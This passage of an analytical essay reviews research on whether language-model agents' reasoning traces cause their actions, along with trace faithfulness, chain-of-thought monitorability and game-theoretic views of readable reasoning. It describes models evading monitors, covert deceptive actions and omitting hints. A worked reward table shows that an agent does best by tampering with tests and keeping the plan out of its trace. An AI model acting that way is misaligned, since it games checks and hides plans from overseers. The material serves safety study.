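The same vector worked less reliably in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where it induced a call on 70.0% of turns that would otherwise have been text and suppressed 36.7% of calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5% of these decisions. Gong and colleagues repeated the main findings in seven models. They show that a model can decide whether to call a tool from a compact internal signal, without writing a trace. Their main experiments don't show whether a trace would override that signal, because the model didn't write one.

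### Where the reasoning does more of the work

How much a probe can find before the model reasons depends heavily on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports the same kind of test on five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Before any reasoning, the probes scored between 0.988 and 1.000 on questions about anachronisms, but only between 0.688 and 0.878 on logical deduction. In general, the probes did worse on the tasks where written reasoning improved the models' accuracy most.

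This fits the earlier results showing that transformers need intermediate tokens to solve some problems. If a model can't work out the final order of five objects in one pass, a probe can't find the answer before the model writes out its reasoning. The model may need little further reasoning when it can determine in one pass that none of its tools fits the request.

Navigation seems to lie between these cases. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid towards a goal square. Their best probe correctly predicted the model's next action 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions.

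The probe's accuracy before reasoning probably underestimates what the network had already worked out. By the end of its reasoning, the model gives nearly all the probability to one action, so a perfect probe would score close to 100%. This probe still missed a third of the actions, and it may have missed some before the reasoning too. But the 25-point rise suggests that the next action became much clearer while the model reasoned.

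For longer plans the pattern was reversed, and the probe was better at predicting the first five or more actions in order from activations before the reasoning than after it, though it got five right only 7.3% of the time. Another probe reconstructed the contents of the grid's squares with about 75% accuracy before the reasoning and 60% after. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the network starts with a rough map and route, then focuses on the next step.

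They also replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's actions only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, at either the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the action. Changing a single layer at the formatting tokens, where their probes had read the information, did not change the actions. A probe can therefore find information in a place where changing it doesn't affect the action.

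### Swapping one trace for another

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests the two-part policy more directly by keeping the memory context fixed and replacing the reasoning trace. Its agents must decide whether to move a file, and each pair of histories differs in whether the file is locked. With their own reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41, and neither model ever moved the locked file.

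The researchers then gave each agent the history in which the file was locked, along with the reasoning the agent had written for the unlocked version. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104. In those pairs, the agents followed the reasoning even though the history showed that the file was locked.

In a harder version, the history included the file's initial state and a later notice that the state had changed. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the outdated state, moving the currently locked file in 17 pairs and the unlocked one in 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. With reasoning taken from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. When the researchers kept the reasoning the same and changed only the history, whether the model moved the file changed in at most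 two pairs.

This is nearly the reverse of the case at the start. Instead of π(a | m, z) = π(a | m), where the trace adds nothing to the memory, the agent comes close to

π(a | m, z) = π(a | z),

where the memory adds almost nothing once the trace is fixed. The history still matters, because the agent normally writes its trace from it, but most of its influence on the action goes through the trace.

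The result comes from two fairly small models and a task where the agent has to keep track of a changing fact, which is where writing should help most. The borrowed reasoning is also unusual, because the agent would seldom write that a locked file is unlocked. The experiment shows that the trace can affect the action. This is compatible with the tool-call experiments, which show that a model can be inclined toward an action before it writes the trace.

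Even one written sentence can change whether a model calls a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would need a tool, then wrote the first sentence of the model's response based on that prediction. If the probe predicted no need, they wrote that the model could solve the problem directly. This cut tool calls by 38% across the models they tested, and accuracy fell by only 1.7%.

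### Knowing that a tool is needed, and calling it

Sun and colleagues' probes predicted whether a model would fail without a tool, regardless of what it did when it had one. They scored between 0.89 and 0.96 in six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The result resembles that of Esakkiraja and colleagues but concerns a different prediction, since a model can encode that a problem is hard and still answer it directly.

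*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models' decisions about using a tool differ from their need for one. The researchers asked four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model if that model answered wrong at least once. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for 817 factual questions. The models' choices did not match their needs on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

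Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and failed to use it when needed on 3.5%. Llama-3.2-3B failed to use it when needed on 39.0%.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. The probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the late-layer activations at the last token before the response. In the two models they traced case by case, the need probe was right in most of the mismatches, where the model called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did. Using the need probe to force or block tool calls reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatches on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%.

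Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, but "knowing" may be too strong. They trained the probe to predict which problems each model would fail. The probe could use any sign of difficulty in the activations, such as long numbers in the question, even if the model never uses that sign to judge its own ability. They note that need was easier to detect in arithmetic, where hard problems look hard. Using a calculator unnecessarily also does little harm, so a model that always uses one may have a sensible habit rather than a belief it fails to act on.

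A gap between written reasoning and action is easier to interpret, since the text shows what the model has worked out. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma2 27B on a game in which it repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average payoffs. They told it to use a standard rule that adds a bonus to each button's average reward so far, with larger bonuses for buttons it has seldom tried. It should then press the button with the highest total.

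Gemma's written calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But after a correct calculation, it chose the best button it had already tried (58%) more often than the best one overall (21%). The paper's introduction gives the first figure as 64%.

The reasoning still affected what the models did. In games with ten buttons, the 27-billion-parameter model tried 65% of them when it reasoned and about 25% when it didn't. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it came close to the best possible play. Gemma therefore seems to struggle mainly with acting on a conclusion that favours an untried option. Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning made smaller versions explore more, but not enough to match the standard rule.

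Some reported gaps between reasoning and action come from how researchers read the trace. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied poker agents in a simulator with a known correct action for every decision. It separated the step from reasoning to a stated conclusion from the step from that conclusion to the action. When the agents put their conclusion in an explicit tag, Claude Haiku 4.5's actions contradicted it 0.7% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner's 1.4%. When Wang extracted the conclusion from ordinary text instead, the apparent contradiction rate was 22% to 26%.

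The mismatch arose earlier, between the reasoning and the conclusion. In about a third of its interpretable errors, Haiku estimated the relevant quantities correctly and stated a rule, then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. In 99.5% of the cases where it misapplied its own rule, it erred towards caution. Random mistakes would fall in both directions, so something other than the stated rule was probably influencing the conclusion.

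Wang's distinction also applies to Gemma. Schmied and colleagues compared the values Gemma calculated with the button it pressed, so their figures don't show whether it reached the right conclusion but didn't act on it, or drew the wrong conclusion from those values because it miscounted an untried button.

A model can also conclude that it should act but fail to carry out the action. When Sun and colleagues told models to reason about whether they needed a tool before deciding, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 79.5% to 31.2%. Both models announced tool calls in their text but hardly ever produced one in a form the surrounding program could run.

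### Idle, incomplete and accurate traces

A trace can affect the action without giving a full account of it, so there are at least three cases to distinguish:

- A trace is *causally idle* if changing it would not change the action. The records agent would run the corrected query whatever it had written about renewals.
- A trace is *causal but incomplete* if it affects the action but leaves out something else that did. The agent might exclude renewed customers because of its reasoning, but think of renewals only because of a remark in the request that it never mentions.
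- A trace is *causal and accurate* if it affects the action and reports the considerations that mattered.

Researchers call a trace *faithful* when it reports the reasoning that produced the answer. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) measures one part of this, how much the answer depends on the network's activations at the reasoning tokens. It defines the rest as "bypass", so a bypass of 1 means the answer does not depend on the trace at all. Individual arithmetic problems ranged from complete bypass to strong dependence on the trace. The model in these examples was DialoGPT-large, an old chat model, so the variation between problems is more informative than the particular scores.

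To test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, researchers give it a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion about the answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

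Young repeated the test with 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency, at 35.5%.

Small differences in these rates mean little, because when Young earlier applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Using a keyword search, he found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

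A reasoning trace can help cause an answer even when it omits a hint that influenced the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measures how much of a hint's effect passes through such a trace. For example, a model might choose answer C 20% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time with one, a total effect of 50 percentage points. The researcher then removes the hint from the question but keeps the reasoning the model wrote under its influence. If the model now chooses C 60% of the time, 40 of the 50 points pass through the trace. The hint may have led the model to look for arguments for C, and those arguments then led to the answer.

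Traces can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary yes-or-no questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. At least one of those answers must be wrong, and a general tendency to say yes may explain both. Models trained to reason did better on this test but still sometimes failed.

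Showing that a trace is accurate is much harder than catching an omission, because each test checks only the influences the researcher thought of. Answering multiple-choice questions with hints also differs considerably from choosing an action as an agent. For the records agent, an engineer could start by replacing the passage about renewals with one that approves the first draft. If the agent then ran the first draft, that would show that the passage affects the deletion. The engineer would still have to vary the wording of the request, the order of the tables and the earlier messages one at a time, and check whether the trace mentioned each change that altered the query.

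## What changes when others can read the reasoning?

When someone reads an agent's reasoning trace and responds to it, the trace works as an external action because it leads to a change in the environment. This is true even if the trace doesn't accurately describe the agent's reasoning. For example, a misleading sentence can lead a monitor to stop the agent.

Some agents are already monitored this way. In 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that reviews a model's whole trajectory for signs that it is bypassing a user's limits or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. On a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low-severity.

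Let d(z) be the probability that a monitor pauses the session after reading the trace z. Under the Auton rule, d(z) would have to be 0 for every trace. Suppose the monitor pauses the session 30% of the time after reading the records agent's faulty first draft, but only 1% of the time after reading the corrected draft. A mistake in the first draft can then stop the session, even if the agent would have found it a moment later.

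The most important readers of an agent's reasoning are other agents, which have their own interests in what it does next, and the developers who train and oversee it. Game theorists and philosophers studied the first kind of reader long before language models wrote reasoning traces.

### A reward for an intention

In Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire with a machine that detects intentions offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in your bank account tomorrow morning.

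The reward depends on your state of mind at midnight, not on anything you do. If a day of illness is as bad as losing $10,000, drinking tomorrow afternoon will leave you $10,000 worse off, whether or not the million has arrived. You can foresee this at midnight, and it is hard to intend something you are sure you will decide against. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on reasons for the act itself, so a reward for intending isn't enough to produce an intention.

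Someone who reliably carried out every intention would collect the million and lose $10,000 to the illness. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is rational. David Gauthier argued that drinking is rational, because the plan as a whole leaves you better off than you would have been without it. Michael Bratman, whose account of intention underlies BDI agents, held that a rational person would not drink once the money no longer depended on it.

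Someone reading a model's trace is in a weaker position than the billionaire, because they see only text. If the trace has no effect on the model's later actions, the model can collect the money by writing that it will drink the toxin, and then not drink it. If the model tends to follow its trace, as the models in the locked-file experiment did, it is closer to Kavka's predicament, because writing the sentence that earns the million may also make it drink.

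### Players who can partly see each other

Game theory usually treats players as *opaque*, which means that if one player changes strategy, the others keep theirs. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops this assumption. A *translucent* player believes that if she changed her strategy, other players might notice and change theirs.

In their opening example, two firms must each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a large penalty p. Each firm has to discuss its decision privately with its board, and believes that the decision will leak with probability ε. A firm that expects the other to cooperate gets 0 by cooperating too. If it decides to sue, it gets r, but with probability ε the other firm finds out and sues as well, so its average payoff is r − εp. Cooperating is better if εp is greater than r. With a reward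 of 1 and a penalty of 20, any leak probability above 5% is enough.

Halpern and Pass ask only what a player believes would happen, once everything had settled, if she switched strategies. They decided against modeling each leak as a move in a longer game because the response to a leak could itself leak, and so on without end. It would also be unclear what a firm "intends" to do if it could revise its plan after every leak.

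*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) applies the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Each player can give up c so that the other gains b, where b is greater than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

An opaque player always does better by defecting, because it saves the cost of 1 whatever the other player does. A translucent player who intends to cooperate has two further beliefs. The other player will cooperate with probability β, and if the first player switches to defecting, the other will detect it with probability α and defect too. Cooperating is then worth βb − c on average. Defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, because the other player now cooperates only if she would have done so anyway and hasn't noticed the switch. So cooperating pays when

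βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, which simplifies to αβb ≥ c.

If β is 0.8, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 and defecting is worth 2.4 × (1 − α). The player should cooperate if α is at least 1/2.4, or about 0.42. For example, defecting is worth 1.2 at α = 0.5, so the player should cooperate, but it is worth 1.68 at α = 0.3, so the player should defect.

In this model α is a belief, which can be wrong. Between agents that read each other's traces, it could also be the actual rate at which a reader catches a planned defection in time. If the other agent reads every trace before it acts, and defectors keep their plans out of the trace 40% of the time, α is 0.6 and cooperation is still the better choice. It no longer is if they succeed 70% of the time, because α falls to 0.3. The benefit of readable reasoning therefore depends on how hard it is for a defector to keep its plan out of the trace.

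Having more readers can make cooperation easier or harder to sustain, depending on the game. In the public goods game, N people each decide how much of a dollar to put into a pot, and every dollar in the pot returns ρ dollars to each of them. Capraro and Halpern show that contributing is worthwhile when αβρ(N − 1) ≥ 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.4 and β = 0.8, α has to be at least 0.63 in a group of four but only 0.21 in a group of ten, because more people might respond to a defection. In price competition, a larger group makes cooperation harder. Firms charge a price between a floor L and a ceiling H, and the cheapest firm takes the whole market, so a single defector leaves the firms charging the high price with no sales. If the floor is half the ceiling and β is 0.8, charging the high price can't be the best choice with five or more firms, even if every defection is certain to be detected.

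### Does translucency explain why people cooperate?

Capraro and Halpern developed their model to explain why people cooperate in laboratory games where defecting pays more. It correctly predicts that cooperation rises with the benefit and falls with the cost. It also fits an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 63% of people defected when they didn't know the other player's choice and 90% when they did. Once the other player has chosen, a leak can't change that choice. But the model predicts that a translucent player who knows the other's choice will always defect, so it doesn't explain the 10% who cooperated.

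The main objection is that players in these experiments are anonymous and sit at separate computers, so they can't reveal their plans to each other. Capraro and Halpern reply that people bring their beliefs into the laboratory from everyday life, where faces and voices give plans away. But they acknowledge that nobody had tested whether people believe they are translucent, or measured α. They also found that a rival theory, in which players care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts all the same patterns in these games. They separate the two theories with a different game, in which a player chooses who gains a sum of money and who loses it. A quarter of players gave the money away, which the rival theory doesn't predict. A player who expects others to see and approve of the gift might make it.

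*Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) places translucency on a spectrum between independent decisions and decisions that others always predict correctly. Seeing more of the other player doesn't guarantee cooperation. Halpern and Pass prove that if players can have any beliefs about how others would respond, then reasoning from the assumption that everyone is rational rules out few strategies. It eliminates a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst payoff, and the same test then applies to the remaining strategies. In the lawsuit example, the payoff from cooperating ranges from −p to 0, and the payoff from suing ranges from r − p, which is negative, to r. Each strategy's best payoff is higher than the other's worst, so both remain, and the theory allows cooperation but doesn't predict it.

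The same problem appears when players can read everything. In a *program equilibrium*, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs before it chooses an action. Two identical programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and neither player gains by submitting a different program. But as Halpern and Pass note, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the game above, that includes outcomes where both players get barely more than 0.

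### When learning in view of others does harm

Like a free thought, free evidence can't make a perfect reasoner's decision worse on average. I. J. Good proved this in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Let u(a) be the value of action a and let e be a possible result of looking at some free evidence. Then

max over a of E[u(a)] ≤ Σ P(e) · (max over a of E[u(a) | e]), where the sum runs over every e.

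On the left, the agent picks one action and keeps it whatever the evidence shows. On the right, it picks the best action for each result. It could still pick the same action every time, so looking at the evidence can't lower its expected payoff.

The proof assumes that looking has no effect on P(e) or on the value of the actions. That is reasonable for a lone decision-maker facing the weather, but it can fail when another agent sees the decision-maker look.

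Chicken is a simple example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, both get 0. When each driver goes straight 10% of the time, neither can do better by changing, and both get −0.1 on average.

If one driver secretly learns the other's choice before making her own, the other still goes straight 10% of the time. She swerves in those cases and goes straight in the rest, so she averages 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8. This is 0.9 more than she would average without looking, as Good's theorem predicts. If the other driver knows that she will look, he goes straight every time, because he can count on her to swerve. She then gets −1, so the same free information leaves her 0.9 worse off than if she hadn't looked.

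Thomas Schelling described advantages of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A person who visibly can't receive messages can be safer than one who is well informed, because there is little point in threatening someone who won't learn of the threat and so can't give in to it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, extended the argument from looking at an opponent to thinking about one in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). An agent can learn about an opponent by reasoning about it. In Chicken, if the opponent predicts that the agent will do this and then swerve, the opponent gains by committing to go straight. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought much, and knows that the other has the same reason. If each agent rushes to commit half the time and otherwise swerves, they crash in a quarter of their games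 and each receive an average payoff of −2.5.

This picture faces several objections. A commitment deters only an opponent that can see or predict it, so a private resolution to go straight makes a crash more likely. An agent could also decide in advance to ignore any commitment that others made only because they expected that agent to give way. Opponents who know this gain nothing by committing first. But that decision is itself an early commitment, and two agents might each consider the other's demand unfair. It is also unclear how often real agents can predict one another well enough for the problem to arise.

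If an opponent can read an agent's trace, the problem is more ordinary, because the opponent doesn't need to predict anything. A purchasing agent might write in its trace that it could pay up to $900 for something it hopes to buy for $700. If the seller's agent can read the trace, the price will probably end up near $900. An agent negotiating over price therefore usually does better to keep its reasoning private, although in the prisoner's dilemma it can gain from letting the other player see that it plans to cooperate.

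### When training scores the trace

Developers can do more than respond to a trace. They can reward it during training, and the Auton framework does so openly. For a full trajectory τ, Cao and colleagues define the reward as

R(τ) = R_outcome(τ) + λ · Σ R_process(z_t).

The first term rewards the result. The second adds up scores for the individual reasoning steps, weighted by λ (unrelated to the λ in Auton's budget formula). The step scores are meant to help with long tasks, where a single reward at the end doesn't show which steps contributed to it.

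Suppose success is worth 1, each step can score up to 1, and the step scores are weighted by λ = 0.1. An agent that fails after ten steps with perfect scores earns 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as one that succeeds after ten steps that score 0. An agent that fails after twenty perfect steps earns 2. A separate penalty for long reasoning would limit the gain from adding steps, but the agent can still earn more by writing steps that score well, whether or not they help with the task.

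Hanna and Corrado count a token as external action if it affects the grade. By this test, scoring the trace turns all of it into external action, so the agent can no longer think in writing without affecting its grade.

Scoring a trace can also make it less useful for learning what the agent is planning. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 if its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, while tampering with the tests always works. To discourage tampering, the developers subtract 0.5 whenever a grader reads the trace and finds a plan to tamper.

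| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Tampers, and the trace describes the plan | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Tampers, and the trace leaves the plan out | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the penalty, the agent has no reason to leave its plan out of the trace, so a monitor that reads the trace has a good chance of finding it. With the penalty, the agent gets a higher reward for honest work than for open tampering, but the highest reward comes from tampering without writing about it. The developers wanted to discourage tampering but have discouraged writing about it instead. Checking whether the test files have changed would be better, since that removes the reward for tampering regardless of what the trace contains.

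### Leaving traces unscored

The main argument for letting a model reason in text that no grader judges is that others can read the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this ability "a new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Their many co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), developers could lose the opportunity by changing the rewards in reinforcement learning or by adopting an architecture that reasons without writing.

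OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A reasoning trace can be monitorable without reporting everything that influenced an action. For example, a monitor that looks for plans to delete a database only needs the trace to mention the deletion. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write out its reasoning to solve the problem, which makes the important part harder to leave out. To track whether traces stay useful, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses a language model to rate their legibility (whether a reader can follow them) and coverage (whether they contain the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer).

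Developers may also shape traces in training to help a model learn long tasks, as Cao and colleagues intend with step scores, to make its reasoning shorter or clearer, or to make it safer. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

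This is evidence that training a model to reason about rules can improve its behaviour, though OpenAI doesn't say that it scored the traces themselves. OpenAI warns that the models may have become better at recognising tests, and that its results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. A developer who trains on the trace therefore risks damaging the evidence that would show whether the training worked.

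A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that such a case may require intervening in training to keep traces readable, or training a second model to translate them into readable text. Leaving traces alone may therefore not be enough to preserve them. But rewarding readability still applies a reward to the trace, and a clear trace can leave something out. A translator has a similar weakness, because its readers can't easily tell a faithful translation from one that is only plausible.

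OpenAI says it doesn't show reasoning traces to its automated graders. This is one of several early guidelines for reinforcement learning, published in September 2026 as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It removes the direct reward for writing traces that please a grader, but some indirect influences remain. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so training that changes how it writes answers may also change how it writes traces.

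Selection can also affect the reasoning without any grader. Auton's second level of training collects attempts that ended in a correct result and trains the model to reproduce them, including their reasoning. The model can learn to write more of that reasoning even if nobody judges what it contains. A developer who compares four versions of a model and releases the one with the least alarming traces has also selected for traces that look harmless. Choosing between versions exerts much weaker pressure than grading, since a choice of one in four conveys at most two bits of information, while pass-or-fail grades on a million traces can convey up to a million bits.

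### How much control models have over their traces

A model can mislead a reader only if it can control what it writes while it reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI began to report how well its models can do this. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes the accompanying study, which gave more than 13 models instructions about their reasoning traces, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2, for example, was told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used it, and then used it four more times. When the instructions applied to final answers instead, success rates rose to between 37.8% and 69.3%.

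GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its traces at a length of 10,000 characters. The study also found that models had up to four percentage points more control when they were told that someone was monitoring them. So an agent may write differently because it thinks someone is monitoring it, even if nobody is.

Later results were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's system card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". According to the overview, Astra has more control over its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and concluded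 that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Lower monitorability makes this figure harder to interpret. If Sol broke the rules 100 times and a monitor caught 80% of the cases, Sol would receive 80 flags. A new model with 40 flags could have broken the rules 50 times if the monitor still caught 80% of cases, or 100 times if it caught only 40%. OpenAI's monitors read actions as well as traces, which limits how much of the drop could come from missed cases. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of checking alignment that don't depend on reading the trace.

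Outside researchers are due to examine some of these claims. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of an assessment that Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November 2026. A team of six will spend four months on questions including whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

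### Reasoning that is never written

A monitor that reads traces also misses any reasoning a model does in its layers without writing it down, and several changes can increase the amount of this unwritten reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of *looped transformers* in Astra alarmed safety experts. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers more than once before it chooses a token, so it can take more steps in a row without writing anything down.

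The experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read how their models reason. Kokotajlo made this point to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable traces. A standard would help because a company that gives up a more efficient design bears the whole loss, while everyone benefits if models remain readable. This is a public goods game, and in Capraro and Halpern's model, contributing is worthwhile only if α, the probability that others notice and respond when a company defects, is high enough. Companies often keep their architectures secret, which lowers this probability.

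Looping gives a model far less room for unwritten reasoning than a long trace gives it for written reasoning. A model with 80 layers that runs through them four times does 320 rounds of computation for each token. Without looping, the same model does 80,000 rounds over a 1,000-token trace. The hardest problems should therefore still require written reasoning, which fits OpenAI's view that the risk lies mainly in tasks that need little reasoning. But each increase in unwritten computation moves more tasks into that group.

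Training, as well as architecture, may affect how easily a model can be monitored through its reasoning trace. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) used two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing a trace, and how well it can control its trace. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without a written trace, as did models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control over the trace. They call these measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

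The earlier study that The Decoder describes found instead that reinforcement learning reduced control over the trace by more than a factor of ten. That result came from training on problems with checkable answers, and the later finding is only that reinforcement learning can increase control, so they could both be true of different models or training methods. Astra's greater control over its trace is a reason not to rely on the earlier result for newer models.

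Unwritten reasoning may also have a structure that researchers can study directly. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported on an internal workspace that a model doesn't write out. If researchers learn to read such a workspace reliably, a developer who used those readings to score the model in training would create the same incentive to keep things out of it.

In the meantime, a developer can test how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* calls for tests of which dangerous tasks a model can do this way, because monitoring its written reasoning offers little protection against them. An engineer could have the records agent choose the query immediately, with no written reasoning, on a copy of the database. If it still excluded the customers who had renewed, it could have found the fault in the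 first draft without writing about renewals. It might then also be able to plan a harmful deletion without mentioning it, and the administrator who reads its log would need another way to catch that.

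## Can internal steps be kept from touching the world?

Every internal step changes the world slightly, because it runs on a physical computer that draws power, fills memory and takes time. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant explain why this is awkward for theories of rational choice by comparing two imaginary characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and changes only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy acts in the real world, which contains her. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of parts, and no screen or controller separates her from it.

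Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic*. An MDP describes a dualistic agent because it separates the agent from the environment. The Auton rule also places all reasoning inside the agent. But a draft query and a customer record are both patterns of electric charge in a memory chip. The border between thinking and acting is part of the model of the agent, and the machine has one only if an engineer has built it.

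The time an agent spends thinking can also give information away. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's service, a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens takes nearly eight minutes. A seller's agent that can't read the buyer's trace can still detect that the buyer took eight minutes to refuse a price. In 1996, the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out secret keys from the time a computer took to use them.

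### Reasoning about an action from the inside

An agent that is part of its environment can have trouble reasoning about what would happen if it acted differently. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants the most money. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so brings more money, and otherwise it takes the $10.

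Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose the agent found a proof of P. It would then take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10 and standard logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can also prove P. With enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

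An agent that stopped searching early would have taken the $10. The longer search does harm because the agent's conclusion determines the fact it is reasoning about. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of how an agent inside the world should compare actions it won't take. They don't expect real machines to fail this way. Language-model agents avoid this failure because they don't search for proofs about their own programs, and the records agent can predict the effect of a query without first predicting whether it will run the query.

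### What a good enough border requires

Engineers can reply that the border between internal steps and the world doesn't need to block every physical effect. The company doesn't care that drafting a query warms a server by a fraction of a degree, as long as its customer records stay the same.

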